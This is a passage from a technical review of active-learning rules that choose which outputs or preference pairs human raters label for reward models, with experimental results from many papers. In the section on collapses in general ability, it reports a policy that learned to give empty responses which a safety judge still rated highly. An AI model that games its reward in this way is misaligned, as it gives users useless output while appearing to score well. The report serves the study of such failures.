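The bound assumes that the pool is a random sample of the population, that losses and label probabilities change smoothly with distance, and that the model has zero loss on every labelled item. Sener and Savarese concede that zero loss isn't entirely realistic. It is even less realistic for preference data, because when raters disagree on a pair, a model could reach zero loss only by memorising their individual votes. Sener and Savarese also train with a different loss function from the one for which they prove the smoothness condition.

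Sener and Savarese's main evidence is therefore experimental. On three image-classification tasks, the core-set rule beat random choice, several uncertainty rules and a clustering rule. Its advantage was smaller with 100 classes than with 10, which is consistent with the factor C in the bound. Even an uncertainty rule with access to the true labels did worse than random choice, which they attribute to similar items within each batch.

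They also reduced the effect of outliers with a slower algorithm that could leave up to one in 10,000 unlabelled images uncovered. It took about six minutes on 50,000 images, including computing distances, and was slightly more accurate than the greedy rule.

### Typicality

Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022), in *Active Learning on a Budget*, propose a rule that avoids unusual items. They define an item's typicality as

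1 / (average distance to its 20 nearest neighbours).

An output whose neighbours are 0.5 away on average has a typicality of 2, while one whose neighbours are 4 away has a typicality of 0.25.

The most typical items tend to be near-copies of one another, so the TypiClust rule clusters the pool first. If raters have judged L items and can judge B more, it makes L + B clusters, so at least B clusters contain no judged item. TypiClust takes the B largest of these and selects the most typical item from each.

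TypiClust therefore compromises between the two aims by spreading labels across the pool while favouring common kinds of item. Hacohen and colleagues capped the number of clusters and dropped any with fewer than five items, so four similar failures in a cluster of their own would never reach a rater.

### Hierarchical sampling

TypiClust takes no account of what the raters say. The hierarchical sampling rule that Dasgupta and Hsu propose does, and moves labels towards clusters that prove mixed. It starts by arranging the pool in a tree, in which each cluster splits into two smaller ones. At first the learner treats the whole pool as one cluster and sends random items from it to raters. When the labels show that smaller clusters are purer, the learner replaces the large cluster with the smaller ones. It chooses the cluster for each new draw with a probability proportional to

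the cluster's share of the pool × an upper limit on its error rate.

The error rate is the share of a cluster's items that would be mislabeled if they all got the same label. A large cluster whose labels all agree so far is soon sampled less often, but sampling from it never stops completely. When the budget runs out, every item gets its cluster's majority label, and a developer can train any kind of model on the labeled items.

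Dasgupta and Hsu describe a case in which random choice would do better than the rule. Suppose clusters A and B each hold half the pool, and the minority label makes up 5% of A and 50% of B. The rule then draws from B about ten times as often as from A. If A could be split into two pure clusters, but any split of B would leave both parts half and half, most of the draws are wasted. Preference data could easily contain a cluster like B, since raters divide evenly on some kinds of pair. But Dasgupta and Hsu show that the damage is limited, because the rule either samples the clusters worth splitting at least half as often as random choice would, or already has an error at most about twice that of the best partition, apart from sampling error.

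The rule also works only if a label means the same thing throughout a cluster. "Good" and "bad" meet this condition, but "A is better" doesn't, because the order of the two responses in a pair is arbitrary. A developer would have to convert each verdict into a label with a consistent meaning, such as whether the longer response won.

In a test on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, hierarchical sampling needed 400 labels to find 50 clusters whose majority labels were about 88% accurate. It beat random choice, but margin sampling overtook it after just over 2,000 labels. By then, the remaining mixed clusters held easily confused digits, such as 3s, 5s and 8s.

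### Rare failures

If 0.1% of outputs contain a particular failure, a random sample of 1,000 outputs has about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing no examples of it. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, raters must label about 3,000 outputs, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each. One example is also unlikely to improve a reward model much. To have a 95% chance of finding at least ten, raters must label about 15,700 outputs.

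Coverage helps a lot when failures are concentrated in a group the developer can separate from the other outputs. In the pool of 10,000, the bad medical answers are 0.1% of all outputs but 10% of medical advice. With 100 labels, equal allocation therefore has a 97% chance of finding at least one, compared with 10% for uniform choice. If the same ten failures were scattered through the chat outputs, equal allocation would do worse than uniform choice, because chat would get 33 labels instead of about 90.

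Dasgupta and Hsu tested their rule, hierarchical sampling, on a similar problem with 43,500 records in seven classes. The smallest class made up 0.014% of the data, or about six records. Random sampling needed more than 8,000 labels on average to find at least one record from every class, and hierarchical sampling needed 880. It saved labels by drawing few records from clusters that already clearly belonged to a single class.

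### Outliers and unhelpful embeddings

The outputs farthest from everything else in a pool are often broken, such as truncated responses or strings of repeated characters. Labeling a few of them may be useful, but a core-set rule keeps selecting them as long as they are the farthest from the outputs already selected, and anyone who can add items to the pool can exploit this. Allowing the rule to leave a few outputs uncovered removes isolated outliers, but not the collective outliers that Karamcheti and colleagues found, because those form whole groups.

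Rules that use distance also depend on the embedding. Suppose two answers are identical except that one recommends 5 milligrams of a drug and the other 50. Their embeddings may be almost the same, although one answer is safe and the other dangerous. Once raters have judged the safe answer, a coverage rule treats the dangerous one as covered. Such a pair would also make λ₂ too large for the core-set bound to be useful.

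A similar problem arises with differences in taste. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) used embeddings from a small, frozen sentence model to cluster data from groups with different preferences. The clusters were poorly separated because the groups differed in style rather than meaning. A developer who clusters responses by topic could therefore miss a group of people who prefer, say, shorter answers.

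Changing the representation can help. When Dasgupta and Hsu clustered newsgroup posts by raw word counts, the clusters matched the labels poorly. Adjusting the counts for how common each word was, or inferring topics first, improved the match. Sener and Savarese found that their rule had a larger advantage when the network also learned from unlabelled images. They attribute this to better features.

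Evidence from language models is mixed. *LearnAlign* (2025), a method for choosing training data for reasoning models, took the highest-scoring problems from each k-means cluster instead of from the whole pool. This gave no significant gain and was sensitive to the number of clusters. *LearnAlign* attributes the result to surface features, which are poor indicators of how much an example improves reasoning. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces* reports that diversity helps, but measures it with a 96-number "topology fingerprint" of each trace. Neither study involved choosing outputs for human raters.

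Sampling preference pairs for diversity also requires choosing what to embed. Covering the range of prompts ensures a variety of topics, but the two responses to a prompt may still be nearly identical. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, argue that a good set of comparisons should explore the embedding space and pair responses with moderate differences in reward. They also found that comparing responses to different prompts made labelling considerably more efficient. Few selection rules are specific to preference data, so *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) had to adapt several of its baselines from methods for choosing instruction-tuning data.

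### When the pool differs from deployment

A representative sample of the pool can give a misleading estimate of the error rate in deployment if the pool has a different mix of requests. Suppose a health service deploys the model from the earlier example, and its users' requests are 65% chat, 5% code and 30% medical. If the error rates within each group stay the same, 4.55% of outputs in deployment will be bad, nearly twice the 2.35% in the pool. Labeling more random outputs from the pool would give a more precise estimate of the pool's error rate, but not of the rate in deployment.

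A developer who knows the deployment mix can weight each label by its group's share of deployment divided by that group's share of the sample. But a proportional sample has one medical label, which would get a weight of 30 and determine almost a third of the estimate. Allocating labels by the deployment mix from the start is better. Neither remedy works for kinds of output that are missing from the pool.

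The breadth of the pool may matter more than the number of labels. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) compared two training sets for models that judge each step of a mathematical solution. One had 100,000 solutions, each to a different, randomly selected problem. The other, PRM800K, had several times as many solutions but covered no more than about 12,000 problems. On a test of finding errors, the model trained on the broader set scored 0.673, and the one trained on PRM800K scored 0.575. The paper attributes the difference to the variety of problems, but the two sets also came from different sources, which may explain part of it.

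### How the budget changes the best rule

In Dasgupta and Hsu's experiment, margin sampling overtook hierarchical sampling as labels accumulated. Hacohen and colleagues later argued that this is a general pattern, in which typical items help most when labels are few and unusual or uncertain ones help most when labels are plentiful.

Their theory divides the data into an easy region and a hard one, each with its own learner. In their example, 80% of the data is easy and its error falls as e^(−x) with x labels. The error on the other 20% falls as e^(−0.1x), ten times more slowly. Labels are in arbitrary units. If m labels match the data's proportions, the total error is

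0.8e^(−0.8m) + 0.2e^(−0.02m).

One more label reduces this by about 0.8e^(−0.8m) in the easy region and by 0.02e^(−0.02m) in the hard one. When m is 1, those reductions are 0.36 and 0.02, so the easy region is the better choice. When m is 10, they are 0.0003 and 0.016. The two are equal at m ≈ 4.7, where the best strategy switches from labeling the easy region to labeling the hard one.

The order depends on the easy region being common. If it held less than about 9% of the data in this example, starting with the hard region would be best. The theory also assumes that the error eventually reaches zero, which it can't do for individual preference labels when raters disagree.

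Hacohen and colleagues tested TypiClust on image datasets with about one to ten labels per class in each round. It clearly beat random choice, while margin sampling, entropy, BALD, the core-set rule and the other active-learning baselines did about as well as random choice or worse. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, a network that also learned from the unlabelled photos reached 93.2% accuracy with ten labels chosen by TypiClust, which Hacohen and colleagues report as a 39.4% improvement over random selection.

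Part of that gain probably comes from covering more classes. Ten random photos include only about 6.5 of the ten classes on average, so the network has no examples of the rest. But TypiClust also beat a random sample balanced across classes, so class coverage can't be the only reason.

Other tests helped isolate the cause. Accuracy fell when the researchers picked a random or atypical item from each cluster, and also when they picked typical items without clustering. They then tested whether uncertainty sampling failed only because a model trained on ten labels can't estimate its own uncertainty. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-10 and used its margins to select uncertain items for another network. This did even worse than using ordinary estimates, so better uncertainty estimates would not have made uncertainty sampling work at this budget.

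Bae and colleagues later compared these rules across a wider range of budgets. The table gives the average difference in accuracy between each rule and random choice, in percentage points, for two of their five datasets. Their own rule, Uncertainty Herding, weights MaxHerding's coverage by the model's uncertainty.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, low budget | CIFAR-10, high budget | ImageNet, low budget | ImageNet, high budget |
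|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin sampling | −0.4 | +2.5 | +1.8 | +0.9 |
| Core-set | −2.7 | −10 | −6.6 | −12 |
| TypiClust | +3.7 | −0.8 | +4.9 | −9.9 |
| MaxHerding | +5.0 | +0.1 | +10.6 | −1.2 |
| Uncertainty Herding | +5.5 | +3.0 | +11.2 | +2.0 |

TypiClust and MaxHerding lost their advantage as the budget grew, as Hacohen and colleagues predicted. Margin sampling fits the prediction less well, since it beat random choice on ImageNet even at low budgets. This may be because the classifier used features from a pretrained network, which could have made its early uncertainty estimates more useful.

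The core-set rule did worse than random choice on all five datasets at every budget, which contradicts Sener and Savarese's results. The two studies used different networks and training methods, and neither experiment shows which difference matters. Developers therefore can't count on a core-set rule to do at least as well as random choice.

A developer can use the budget effect only if they know whether their budget counts as low or high. Hacohen and Weinshall proposed a test for this in *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023). The test requires many training runs and sets aside some labels for validation, which is a serious drawback when labels are few. No code for it was public, and Bae and colleagues got very inconsistent results when they tried to replicate it. Hacohen and Weinshall also found that selecting the most atypical item from each cluster beats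 random choice at high budgets, although other rules do better still.

Later rules adjust the balance between coverage and uncertainty gradually instead of switching at one point. *TUCO* (2026), a paper on choosing demonstrations for training robots, lists several that weight coverage by uncertainty or change the balance as the model improves.

These thresholds, such as ten labels per class, are hard to apply to preference data because preference pairs have no classes comparable to the cats and lorries in a photo dataset. Hacohen and colleagues expect that for a complex task, even a large number of labels may be a low budget. A few thousand comparisons could therefore be a low budget for a reward model that scores responses to every kind of request, but a high one for a model that scores only summaries.

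## Rules that combine uncertainty with coverage

Developers order labels in batches, because raters work in parallel and retraining a model after every label would take too long. A selection rule therefore has to pick hundreds of pairs of outputs using one version of the model. That version is usually uncertain about similar pairs, so many of the pairs it ranks highest are near-copies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that diversity matters most when many queries go out together, but that few researchers optimise whole batches, because the computation is intractable.

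### What a batch teaches

Suppose the pool holds three pairs and raters can judge two. One pair compares summaries of a post about a breakup, the second is an exact copy of the first, and the third compares summaries of a post about a car. Four ensemble members predict 0.95, 0.95, 0.05 and 0.05 for the breakup pair and its copy, and 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 for the car pair. BALD, which estimates how much one label would reveal about which member is right, gives the breakup pair and its copy 0.71 bits each and the car pair 0.53 bits.

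| Batch | Sum of BALD scores (bits) | Information in the two labels together (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Breakup pair and its copy | 1.43 | 0.88 |
| Breakup pair and car pair | 1.24 | 1.24 |

The two copies are the worse batch, even though their single scores have the highest sum. Both copies can only separate the first two members from the last two, so their labels together provide at most one bit, not 1.43. After the first label, a second vote on the same comparison adds only 0.17 bits, while the car pair adds its full 0.53 because it divides the members differently.

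### BatchBALD and BADGE

*BatchBALD* (2019) scores the batch as a whole:

BatchBALD = H(all labels together) − mean of the members' own H(all labels together).

The entropies now cover every combination of verdicts across the batch, so information that two labels share counts once. Finding the best batch would mean comparing every possible set of items, so the method builds one greedily, adding one item at a time and choosing whichever raises the joint score most. In the example, it takes the breakup pair or its copy first and then the car pair. Because additions bring diminishing returns, a greedy batch always has at least 63% of the information in the best one. *BatchBALD* reports that its batches were more varied than BALD's and gave better results.

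The drawback is that each added two-way comparison doubles the number of possible sets of verdicts, from 1,024 for ten comparisons to about 2 × 10^96 for 320. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) replaces the exact calculation with an approximation, tested on images and text, that saves the most time on large batches.

BADGE avoids the joint calculation, and it doesn't need an ensemble. Ash (2019), in *Deep Batch Active Learning by Diverse, Uncertain Gradient Lower Bounds*, represents each item by the gradient it would produce in the model's last layer if the model's own prediction turned out to be right. *Cold-start Active Learning through Self-supervised Language Modeling* (2020) sets out the formula for classifiers. For a preference pair with a linear reward, it becomes

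(ŷ − p) z,

where p is again the predicted probability that A wins, z is the difference in embeddings, and ŷ is 1 if the model favours A and 0 if it favours B. The vector's length is |z| times the smaller of p and 1 − p. It is short if the model is confident, and also if the two responses are nearly identical.

BADGE then picks items with k-means++, a procedure for choosing well-separated starting points for clusters. After the first item, it draws each new one with probability proportional to the squared distance from its vector to the nearest vector already chosen. An item 0.5 away is 100 times as likely to be drawn next as one 0.05 away, and an exact copy of a chosen item cannot be drawn.

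Ash reports that BADGE did as well as or better than other methods across batch sizes and network designs, while the others succeeded only in some settings. But BADGE, like plain uncertainty sampling, will rarely send a confident error to raters, because a confident prediction gives a short gradient vector even when it is wrong.

### BAL-PM

Melo and colleagues designed BAL-PM (Bayesian Active Learner for Preference Modeling) for batches of 320 comparisons. They considered joint scoring impractical at that size, even in greedy versions. They thought redundant comparisons within batches might explain why Gleave and Irving had found no benefit from active selection.

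BAL-PM runs every prompt and response through a frozen language model once and stores the embeddings. It then trains an ensemble of adapters, small networks with a few million parameters each, to predict preferences from those embeddings. Retraining the ensemble after each batch therefore takes little compute. An experiment took about a day on a single graphics processor, even with a base model of 140 billion parameters, though computing that model's embeddings took another four days.

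The score for a pair with prompt x is

BALD + β [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d].

The first term is the adapters' disagreement. The bracket estimates how much the prompt would add to the entropy of the selected prompts, which measures how widely they spread through the embedding space. D(x) is twice the distance from x to its 13th nearest neighbour among all prompts, so it is large where prompts are sparse. n(x) is the number of prompts already selected within that neighbourhood. ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. Melo and colleagues tuned the settings β and d to 0.01 and 1.

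With d = 1, the first selected prompt in a neighbourhood lowers the bracket by 1, the second by a further 1/2 and the third by another 1/3. Multiplied by β, these penalties are 0.01, 0.005 and 0.0033. They would make no difference to the BALD scores in the breakup example, but they kept repeated prompts out of almost every real batch, so the adapters' scores were probably much closer together than in that example.

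BAL-PM updates n(x) after every pick, which only requires counting, but leaves the BALD scores unchanged until the batch is complete, so it doesn't calculate how informative the labels would be together. Instead, it treats similar prompts as redundant, so it would penalise a second pair with the same prompt even if comparing the responses required a completely different judgement.

#### What the experiments found

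The pool was the 92,858 Reddit comparisons that Gleave and Irving had used, with real human labels. Melo and colleagues ran 75 rounds of 320 labels, 24,000 in total, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds. They compared BAL-PM with random choice, BALD and three rules that draw pairs at random with probabilities based on their BALD scores. They tested the resulting preference models on 50,719 other Reddit comparisons and on 2,284 comparisons of CNN and Daily Mail news summaries, a kind of text the pool did not contain.

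BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random choice to reach the same performance on Reddit, and 68% fewer on news. It also beat the three randomised rules on both tests. BALD alone was no better than random choice on Reddit, though it helped somewhat on news. With 24,000 labels, BAL-PM performed about as well as a model trained on all 92,858 labels.

BALD struggled because its batches repeated many prompts. The pool had only about 14,000 distinct prompts, so each appeared in six or seven pairs on average. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct, and the first batch included some prompts more than ten times. Random selection repeated few prompts within a batch but kept reusing prompts from earlier rounds.

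Removing either part of the BAL-PM score made the results worse, so variety alone doesn't account for the saving. Replacing BALD with the entropy of the mean prediction also made them much worse, as one would expect when raters often disagree. On Reddit, the full method needed about 20% fewer labels than a version that estimated the spread of prompts using only the selected prompts, not the rest of the pool. Changing β by a factor of ten did little harm, but changing it by a factor of 100 made the results worse.

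Variety still mattered with larger language models. With base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM saved 31% to 33% of labels on Reddit, and BALD still gave no benefit. Although β stayed fixed, the entropy term contributed most in early batches and less as the selected prompts filled the space, so later choices depended more on the adapters' disagreement. Hacohen and colleagues also recommend moving from coverage to uncertainty as the budget grows.

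The label counts exclude another 33,083 human comparisons that Melo and colleagues used to decide when to stop training and to tune the settings. That is more than the 24,000 labels the rule selected. Random choice also used these comparisons to decide when to stop, but it has no β to tune. A project starting without labels would have to collect a validation set or borrow settings from earlier work. Melo and colleagues used the same β for every dataset and base model, which suggests that borrowing could work.

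The savings are also measured in terms of the average log-likelihood of held-out human labels. Unlike accuracy, this depends on how well a model predicts the strength of a preference. If 70% of raters prefer A, a prediction of 0.7 scores better on average than 0.6 or 0.9, although all three have the same accuracy. Melo and colleagues did not train a language model on the resulting rewards, but in a simulation where each prompt and response was a single number between 0 and 1, a higher log-likelihood went with a better policy. This is weak evidence that the 33% saving would carry over to training a better chatbot.

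### Active Reward Modeling

Shen and colleagues combine coverage and uncertainty in one quantity. Their method, Active Reward Modeling (February 2025), applies D-optimal design to a whole batch, maximising the determinant of its Fisher information:

det( Σ p(1 − p) zzᵀ ).

The vector z comes from the last hidden layer of the current reward model. The rule favours pairs with uncertain verdicts and pairs whose z vectors point in different directions.

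Suppose z is (1, 0) for the breakup pair and its copy and (0, 1) for the car pair, and p is 0.5 for all three. Choosing the breakup pair and its copy gives a determinant of 0.5 × 0 = 0, because neither provides information about the second direction. Choosing the breakup and car pairs gives 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625.

Searching every possible batch is impossible here too, so Shen and colleagues start from the information that labels on all candidates would supply, M, and measure how fast the determinant would fall if one pair counted for less. Apart from a constant, this gives each pair the score

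p(1 − p) zᵀM⁻¹z.

In the example, the car pair scores 1, while each copy scores 0.5 because the copies share a direction. The approximation therefore lowers the scores of crowded groups, but exact copies always tie. If a pool holds ten copies of a pair, selecting the top scores will tend to take all ten or none. Shen and colleagues suggest drawing pairs at random in proportion to their scores as an alternative, which would make this less likely.

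Shen and colleagues compared eight methods on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness prompts, with responses from three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round, a method chose between 125 and 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates. Two methods used the determinant, and one of these also counted the information from earlier batches. Both ranked 500 responses per prompt more accurately, picked responses with higher rewards, and gave more stable results than the other six methods, which included random choice, entropy, BatchBALD and a determinant without the factor p(1 − p). Shen and colleagues plot these results as curves over five runs and don't give a single percentage saving.

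The two determinant methods worked better with smaller batches, as expected if some redundancy remains within a batch. Retraining on 10,000 labels took only minutes because the reward model was a small network on stored embeddings, so a developer could send out 125 pairs at a time if raters can work in batches that small. Entropy-based selection benefited the most from comparing responses to different prompts.

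Shen and colleagues used public reward models to supply all the labels and to score the results, so their experiment has none of the human disagreement that wastes labels in practice. When Zhao and Jun used people's choices from the same Anthropic data, D-optimal design levelled off after a good start. Zhao and Jun also trained only a final linear layer, whereas Shen and colleagues retrained a network with three hidden layers. Either the source of the labels or the layers trained could explain the conflicting results.

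### DUO

Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, add a third requirement. They argue that a label is wasted if it improves the reward model only for behaviour that the policy no longer produces. DUO (Diverse, Uncertain, On-policy) trains simulated robots from comparisons of short stretches of movement, and it selects queries in three stages:

1. It calculates how likely the current policy would be to take the actions in each stored recording, and samples only from recordings with above-average likelihood. This lets it reuse old recordings that are still relevant.
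2. It cuts those recordings into segments and pairs them at random. It drops every pair on which all three reward networks favour the same segment, and keeps the pairs with the widest gap between the highest and lowest prediction.
3. It clusters the remaining pairs with k-means and sends raters the pair closest to each cluster's centre. The number of clusters, and so of queries, depends on the data.

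DUO clusters pairs by the difference in predicted reward at each moment of the two segments, whereas BAL-PM compares prompt embeddings and Active Reward Modeling compares response features. Feng and colleagues chose predicted rewards because robots can fail in many ways that look different but deserve the same low score, and raters needn't see them all. But this makes coverage depend on the reward model. If the model gives a good movement and a bad one the same rewards, DUO may put them in one cluster and query only one of them. The second stage also removes any pair that the three networks confidently misjudge in the same way.

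Feng and colleagues tested DUO on seven control tasks, with five runs per method on each task. A program that knew the true reward answered the queries. DUO learned better policies than nearly all of the five rival methods, though QPA did slightly better at making a simulated cheetah run. On a door-opening task, all methods ended at about the same success rate, but DUO used only about 2,760 queries. The rivals' query budget is 5,000 in the paper's text but 4,000 in its plot of the same results, so DUO used either 45% or 31% fewer queries.

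DUO also spread its queries over a longer period because clustering often left fewer queries than a full batch. When the researchers slowed the competing methods' querying to match DUO's on one walking task, those methods improved, so timing explains part of DUO's advantage there. DUO still performed better, and removing any of its three stages hurt performance.

The only test with a human rater involved one person, already familiar with the task, who answered 150 queries for DUO and 150 for PEBBLE, the method DUO builds on. The task was to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave a hind leg. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. Feng and colleagues leave testing DUO on language models to future work. The first stage would be easy to compute for a language model, which assigns a probability to every response. However,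 a response has no obvious equivalent of the moment-by-moment rewards that DUO clusters.

### Pipelines in production

Companies have published less about how they choose items for raters, and outsiders can't check most of what they report. The most detailed account is OpenAI's *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes how the company trained a classifier to detect sexual, hateful, violent, self-harm and harassing content. Raters judged single texts instead of pairs. Most kinds of undesired content were rare. For example, only 0.017% of sampled user prompts contained hateful threats.

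OpenAI first drew a large random sample of production traffic and scored it with the latest classifier. It then chose texts for labelling in three ways. The first picked texts at random, the second picked at random from texts that scored above a threshold in some category, and the third picked texts with scores closest to 0.5. Only the first can pick a harmful text that the classifier confidently scores as safe.

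Finally, OpenAI combined the streams and weighted each group of texts with the same metadata by the square root of its size. If a source with 10,000 texts gets a weight of 100 and a source with 100 texts gets a weight of 10, the larger one supplies 10 times as many labels instead of 100 times as many. This was the pipeline's only explicit step to increase variety. Markov and colleagues did not try diversity-based sampling because of computing limits.

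An experiment compared the pipeline with random choice, starting both from 6,000 labelled public texts. In each of three rounds, the classifier scored 500,000 production texts and each method chose about 2,000. About 40% of the texts the pipeline chose had at least one undesired label, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random. The increase by category ranged from 10 times for sexual content involving minors to 22 times for hateful threats, which made up 0.03% of labelled texts with random choice and 0.67% with the pipeline. At those rates, 6,000 labelled texts would include about two hateful threats with random choice and 40 with the pipeline.

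A stream that selects high-scoring texts is bound to collect more undesired content, so these multiples alone don't show that the labels improved the classifier more. Markov and colleagues also report larger gains in classification than with random choice for every category, with improvements of up to tenfold for rare ones. They measured these gains on about 5,500 production texts. If that set had the same mix as the traffic, it would contain only about two hateful threats, too few to measure progress on that category reliably. OpenAI produced all the figures itself, using data it could not share for privacy and legal reasons, and the comparison doesn't separate the contributions of the three streams.

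Even after several rounds, some categories had hardly any examples. OpenAI then used the few it had to prompt a language model for similar texts, and sent those to raters. Better selection couldn't have solved this, because the pool contained so few of these examples.

Google has relied more heavily on clustering. In *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation*, Qiao, Dogra and colleagues (2024) removed duplicate ads, clustered the rest, had a language model review one ad per cluster and applied its verdict to the whole cluster. They report that this cut the number of reviews by a factor of more than 1,000 and doubled recall, the share of offending ads found, compared with an earlier model that did not use a language model. Copying verdicts requires good embeddings, because an offending ad placed in a harmless cluster passes without review. Embeddings that captured similarity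 across media, such as text and images, gave better results than those based on one medium. Because a model did the reviewing, the method saved computing rather than human labour.

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Google Research, August 2025) describes a method that uses human experts. According to a blogger's summary (joejoe1313, 2025), the method concentrates on examples near the decision boundary, where the model struggles, and sends them to experts over five or six rounds. The summary reports that 250 to 450 expert labels replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced ones and improved a 3.25-billion-parameter model's agreement with experts by 55% to 65%.

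Those counts represent a 220- to 400-fold reduction. The 10,000 in the title is the largest reduction Google claims for its production systems, and all of these figures come from the company itself. The experiment changed both the raters and the selection rule. Experts may have given better labels than crowd workers, and having them label a few hundred randomly chosen examples might have produced much of the same benefit. To measure what the selection rule contributed, Google would have to give the same experts a random sample of the same size.

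## Tests against random choice when the policy generates the pool

Most of the savings described above came from fixed pools. A random sample from an on-policy pool already shows raters what the policy currently does, including its newest mistakes, so a selection rule may have less to add. BAL-PM saved a third of the labels on a fixed pool of human comparisons, but that doesn't show that a selection rule would save any on an on-policy pool.

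### A test with four policies

Oh and colleagues fine-tuned four open models, Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-2B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on preferred responses from existing datasets. They then trained each model with DPO on newly generated responses, choosing the pairs to label either at random or with an active rule. Both methods used the same number of labels. The three tasks were avoiding harmful answers, giving helpful ones and following general instructions, with 10,000 examples for each.

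Judge models supplied all the labels. They were DeBERTa, a small and deliberately weak reward model; Skywork-Reward-V2, a strong open reward model; Beaver-7B, which specialised in safety; and three sizes of GPT-5. The judge that labelled the pairs also compared the trained policy's responses with those of the starting model. A win rate of 50% in this comparison means no improvement.

Oh and colleagues report 27 combinations of task, judge and policy, with three runs of each method. The table shows the number of combinations in which each method had the higher average win rate.

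| Judge | Combinations | Random choice higher | Active rule higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 (three sizes) | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| All | 27 | 17 | 10 |

In four of the ten combinations where the active rule came out ahead, it led by two percentage points or less. In the other six, some policies trained on random pairs had lost much of their general ability, which lowered the average for random choice.

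With the GPT-5 judges, the strongest used, random choice beat the active rule by 3 to 19 percentage points. The largest difference was for Qwen3-1.7B on harmlessness, where the win rates were 85% for random choice and 66% for the active rule, each with a standard deviation of about one point. On general instructions, Qwen2.5-7B had win rates of only 49% to 52% under the active rule, so training had almost no benefit. Oh and colleagues conclude only that active selection gives no consistent gain.

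### Collapses in general ability

Oh and colleagues also scored every policy on seven standard benchmarks before and after training. On harmlessness, Gemma-2B's scores fell with random choice, by an average of 9.6 points with the Beaver judge and 12.4 points with DeBERTa. With the active rule, its scores hardly changed.

Results varied widely between runs. Three runs would give a mean loss of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9 if one lost about 28 points and the other two lost almost nothing. In one run that collapsed, Gemma-2B was trained on Beaver's labels, and its average response shrank from 206 characters to 59 after 200 training steps. By step 500, all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. A safety judge may have preferred the empty responses because they can't be harmful.

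Oh and colleagues suggest that selection may stabilise training when a policy is prone to collapse, but the evidence is thin. Policies lost more than nine points on average in six of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three with the active rule. All three of the active rule's losses were on general instructions, and in one of those combinations the policies trained on random pairs improved slightly. Neither method led to a collapse with a GPT-5 judge, so a better judge may protect against collapse more reliably than selection does, although the GPT-5 runs also used a lower learning rate.

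### What the active rule selected

The rule that Oh and colleagues tested, which follows earlier work by Muldrew and colleagues, starts by ranking prompts. For each prompt x, the policy writes M responses, and the prompt's score is

−(1/M) Σ log π(y|x),

where π(y|x) is the probability the policy gave to response y. The score is high if the policy's wording is hard to predict. That is a different matter from whether the raters' verdict is hard to predict: a request for a poem can produce thousands of different poems, some of them plainly better than others. As written, the formula also adds up the log-probabilities of all the words without dividing by their number, so it favours prompts with long responses.

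The rule then selects pairs from the highest-ranked prompts, taking those with the widest gap in implied reward. Margin sampling would rank these pairs last. The experiment therefore tests one mixed rule and provides little evidence about uncertainty sampling in the usual sense. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one active rule and no policy above 7 billion parameters. They attribute the result to strong pretraining and to the variety already present in new responses, but they didn't vary either, so this explanation remains a hypothesis.

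They also object to the computing time. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the policy took 181 seconds with the active rule, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds with random choice. This is a serious drawback when a judge model labels pairs in moments. But if each cycle sent 64 pairs to human raters at five minutes a pair, rating would take more than five hours, and the three extra minutes of computing would add less than 1%. With human labels, the rule's poor results are a much bigger drawback than its running time.

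### Choosing close pairs instead

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of choosing response pairs to label: pairs with the smallest gap in implied reward, pairs with the widest gap, and random pairs. Llama-3-8B, first trained on 10,000 labelled examples, wrote eight responses to each of 20,000 new prompts, which gives 28 possible pairs per prompt. PairRM, a small reward model, labelled the pairs and compared the trained policies' responses with GPT-4's. GPT-4 also judged the results, in case a policy had learned to exploit PairRM.

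Policies trained on the pairs with the smallest gaps performed best, followed by those trained on randomly chosen pairs, then those trained on the pairs with the widest gaps. The order was the same whether Yang and colleagues picked one pair per prompt or picked among prompts. A policy trained on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest gaps got worse when they added the remaining 5,000 pairs, which had the widest gaps.

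Yang and colleagues then repeated the process for three rounds of 5,000 labels. Policies trained on close pairs improved in every round, while those trained on random pairs improved at first and then declined. Collecting more of the labels in early rounds worked about as well as splitting them evenly, but collecting more in late rounds worked less well. They suggest that a good policy after the first round writes better responses for the later rounds.

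The second stage of the rule in Oh and colleagues' experiment is a likely cause of the rule's failure, since it picks exactly the pairs that did worst here. These results don't show how much human effort close pairs would save. Yang and colleagues note that they treated every label as taking equal effort, although some pairs are harder for people to judge.

### Selection on problems with right answers

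*COACT* (Xu, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) found more benefit from selection on mathematics and physics problems. In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote new solutions and GPT-5, given the correct answers, labelled 300 pairs. The table shows the final policies' accuracy with random choice and with a rule that combines response entropy with a confidence score for the predicted preference.

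| Policy and problems | Before training | Random choice | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, school mathematics | 23.5% | 34.6% | 39.4% |
| Llama3-8B, competition mathematics | 4.6% | 12.1% | 13.1% |
| Llama3-8B, physics | 7.7% | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, school mathematics | 88.4% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
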